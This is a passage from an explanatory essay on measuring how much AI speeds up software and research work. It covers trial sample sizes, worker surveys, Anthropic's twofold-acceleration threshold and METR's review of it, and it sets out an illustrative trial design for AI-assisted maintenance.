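Detecting a saving half as large takes more than four times as many tasks. Checking a milestone of "at least 20%" also takes far more than 200 tasks, because the trial has to rule out all savings below 20%, not just zero.

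These figures are based on every task being independent, but tasks by the same person resemble each other. Suppose that differences between people account for a fifth of the variation and that each person does 20 tasks, all with AI or all without. The required number of tasks then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. To detect a 20% saving, each group would need about 970 tasks from 49 people.

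If everyone does some tasks with AI and some without, most of the differences between people cancel out. But AI may save one developer 40% of their time and another none, so a trial with 200 tasks from four developers would mainly measure the effect on those four.

Forecasts of task times can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in METR's first trial also holds on the log scale, forecasts would explain 36% of the variation. The number of tasks needed would then fall from 200 to about 130, or from 900 to about 580.

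### Surveys and hypothetical trades

A survey costs much less than a trial. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI asked 9,000 workers at 100 companies about its products in 2025 and found that they saved an average of 40 to 60 minutes a day. In the same period, Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations and estimated that Claude reduced the time people's tasks took by 80%.

The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. If AI saves 80% of the time on tasks that would take a total of 62 minutes a day without it, it saves about 50 minutes a day. The definition of a milestone therefore has to specify whether the saving applies to the tasks people do with AI or to all their work.

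Neither company observed how long the work would have taken without AI. OpenAI also surveyed people three to four weeks after they started, when enthusiasm may be high. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which trust in AI teammates tended to decline over time because people had overestimated them at first. Repeating the survey with the same people a year later would test for a similar decline.

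Small surveys of experts have a different weakness, which is imprecision. In a July post on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) notes that 4 of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. Even if the 18 were a random sample of a larger staff, the share of that staff who agreed could be anywhere from 9% to 45%. METR still hopes that carefully worded questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, will produce useful results. For example, researchers could ask people to estimate how much time AI saves them on tasks that someone has also timed, then use the difference to correct their other answers.

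OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, instead of asking them for a multiplier. The median answers were 30% of a team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. But turning these answers into uplift requires a theory of how research works.

The 40% implies a 1.7-fold gain per person only if output is proportional to headcount, and a research team also needs computing power. Suppose its output is

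Y = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is headcount, C is computing power and a is the weight of headcount. Losing 40% of the people and losing 30% of the computing power do the same damage when a is about 0.41. Either loss would leave about 81% of the output, so agents would be worth only about 23% more output to the team. The answers fit both a large gain per person and a modest gain for the research as a whole.

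The question also doesn't specify the alternative. Someone who imagines going back to last year's agents should offer less than someone who imagines having none. The choice is also hypothetical, since nobody has to give anything up. OpenAI could make it real by offering teams extra computing power if they went without agents for a month. The teams that accepted would form a comparison group, though they probably benefit less from agents than most teams do.

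### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's early warning threshold requires AI to cause a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement doesn't specify a number.

The policy used to put more weight on replacing people. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that under the 2025 version, new protections would apply if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or accelerate scaling too much. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report objected that the company had overlooked, in its argument, the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. The twofold threshold covers that possibility, because a company could double its pace while people stayed in charge of every project.

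A threshold for "sustained" acceleration needs to specify a length of time. For example, an index might normally rise 14 points a year, until one unusual model adds 14 extra points and the old pace then resumes. The average pace would be twice the old one over one year, but only 1.5 times over two years. A threshold could avoid this ambiguity by requiring the average pace to be twice the old one over, say, 18 months and at least four models.

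The word "attributable" makes a larger difference. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old pace and would have been about 1.2 times without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. With the same division of credit, the total would have to reach about 2.7 for AI alone to double the pace. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well above its central estimate.

A company could test how much AI contributes to its research progress by giving some teams older agents for a few months and comparing what they achieve with what other teams achieve using the same computing power. The comparison would probably understate AI's effect, because the teams with older agents would still use software and data that their colleagues had produced with newer ones. A company in a race also has a reason not to run the test, since it would slow down part of its research.

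The alternative is to calculate the effect from a model of how research works, as Kwa did for Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise is therefore possible only if the extra code needs less other work or much of it is waste. The calculation can rule out some simple explanations, but it can't show that research became faster. METR wrote in July that the link between code and research productivity is difficult to establish.

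The dispute over whether Anthropic has met its threshold began with its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

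METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The two organizations therefore nearly agree on the number but disagree on how to describe a result so close to the threshold of 2. No current method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a wide enough interval to imply very roughly a 40% chance that the total pace had at least doubled. That is a high probability for an early-warning threshold, which should trigger well before a crossing is more likely than not. It is weak evidence that AI doubled the pace, because part of the speed-up had other causes.

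Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team had some internal disagreements. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the analysis because of Anthropic's redactions, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists in a table the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic can also change its policy at any time, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A threshold would be more credible if the company published the calculation and the required probability beforehand and let an outside body decide whether the threshold had been met.

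### An illustrative milestone for assisted maintenance

The following hypothetical milestone concerns experienced developers who keep charge of their work.

| What to fix | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | A named AI tool saves experienced maintainers at least 20% of their working time without a large loss of quality |
| People | 60 developers from 60 established projects, each with at least three years on the project and three months of practice with the tool |
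| Tasks | 18 open issues per developer, chosen by another maintainer. They take about two hours each by hand, and the developer forecasts every time before the draw |
| Comparison | A random draw assigns nine issues to the tool and nine to work without generative AI. Nobody may swap or withdraw an issue |
| Tool | One registered version of the model and harness, the same for everyone |
| Pay | $150 an hour in both conditions, for a trial of two working weeks |
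| Time | The developer's own minutes, from screen recordings, including instructions, checking and repairs after review. An issue still unfinished after eight hours counts as eight hours |
| Pass mark for time | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above a 20% saving |
| Pass mark for quality | Two other maintainers, who don't know which changes involved AI, decide together whether to accept each first submission. The 95% interval must rule out a fall of more than 8 points in the acceptance rate |
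| Other results | Reviewers' time, elapsed time and serious faults found within six months, all published without a pass mark |
| Refusals | If more than one invited developer in ten declines because of the unaided tasks, the trial gives no verdict |
| Expiry | The result lapses after a year, or earlier if the tool's maker replaces the model |
| Who decides | An independent organization, which registers the analysis before the draw and publishes every trial |

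The design has 540 tasks in each condition. The calculation assumes the same spread of 0.8, forecasts as accurate as those in METR's first trial, and savings that vary moderately between developers (a standard deviation of 0.2 in log time). To pass the time test, the tool would need a measured saving of about 27%. A tool with a true saving of 30% would pass about four times in five, and one with a true saving of exactly 20% about one time in forty.

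If reviewers accepted 80% of the changes in both conditions, the tool would pass the quality test about nine times in ten. There is no pass mark for serious faults because 540 tasks are too few to rule out a rise from 5% to 8% with much confidence.

If the true saving were 30%, the developers would work about 1,840 hours in total. Their pay alone would come to about $275,000, four times the combined cost of the agent's runs and the reviews in the autonomous engineering milestone.
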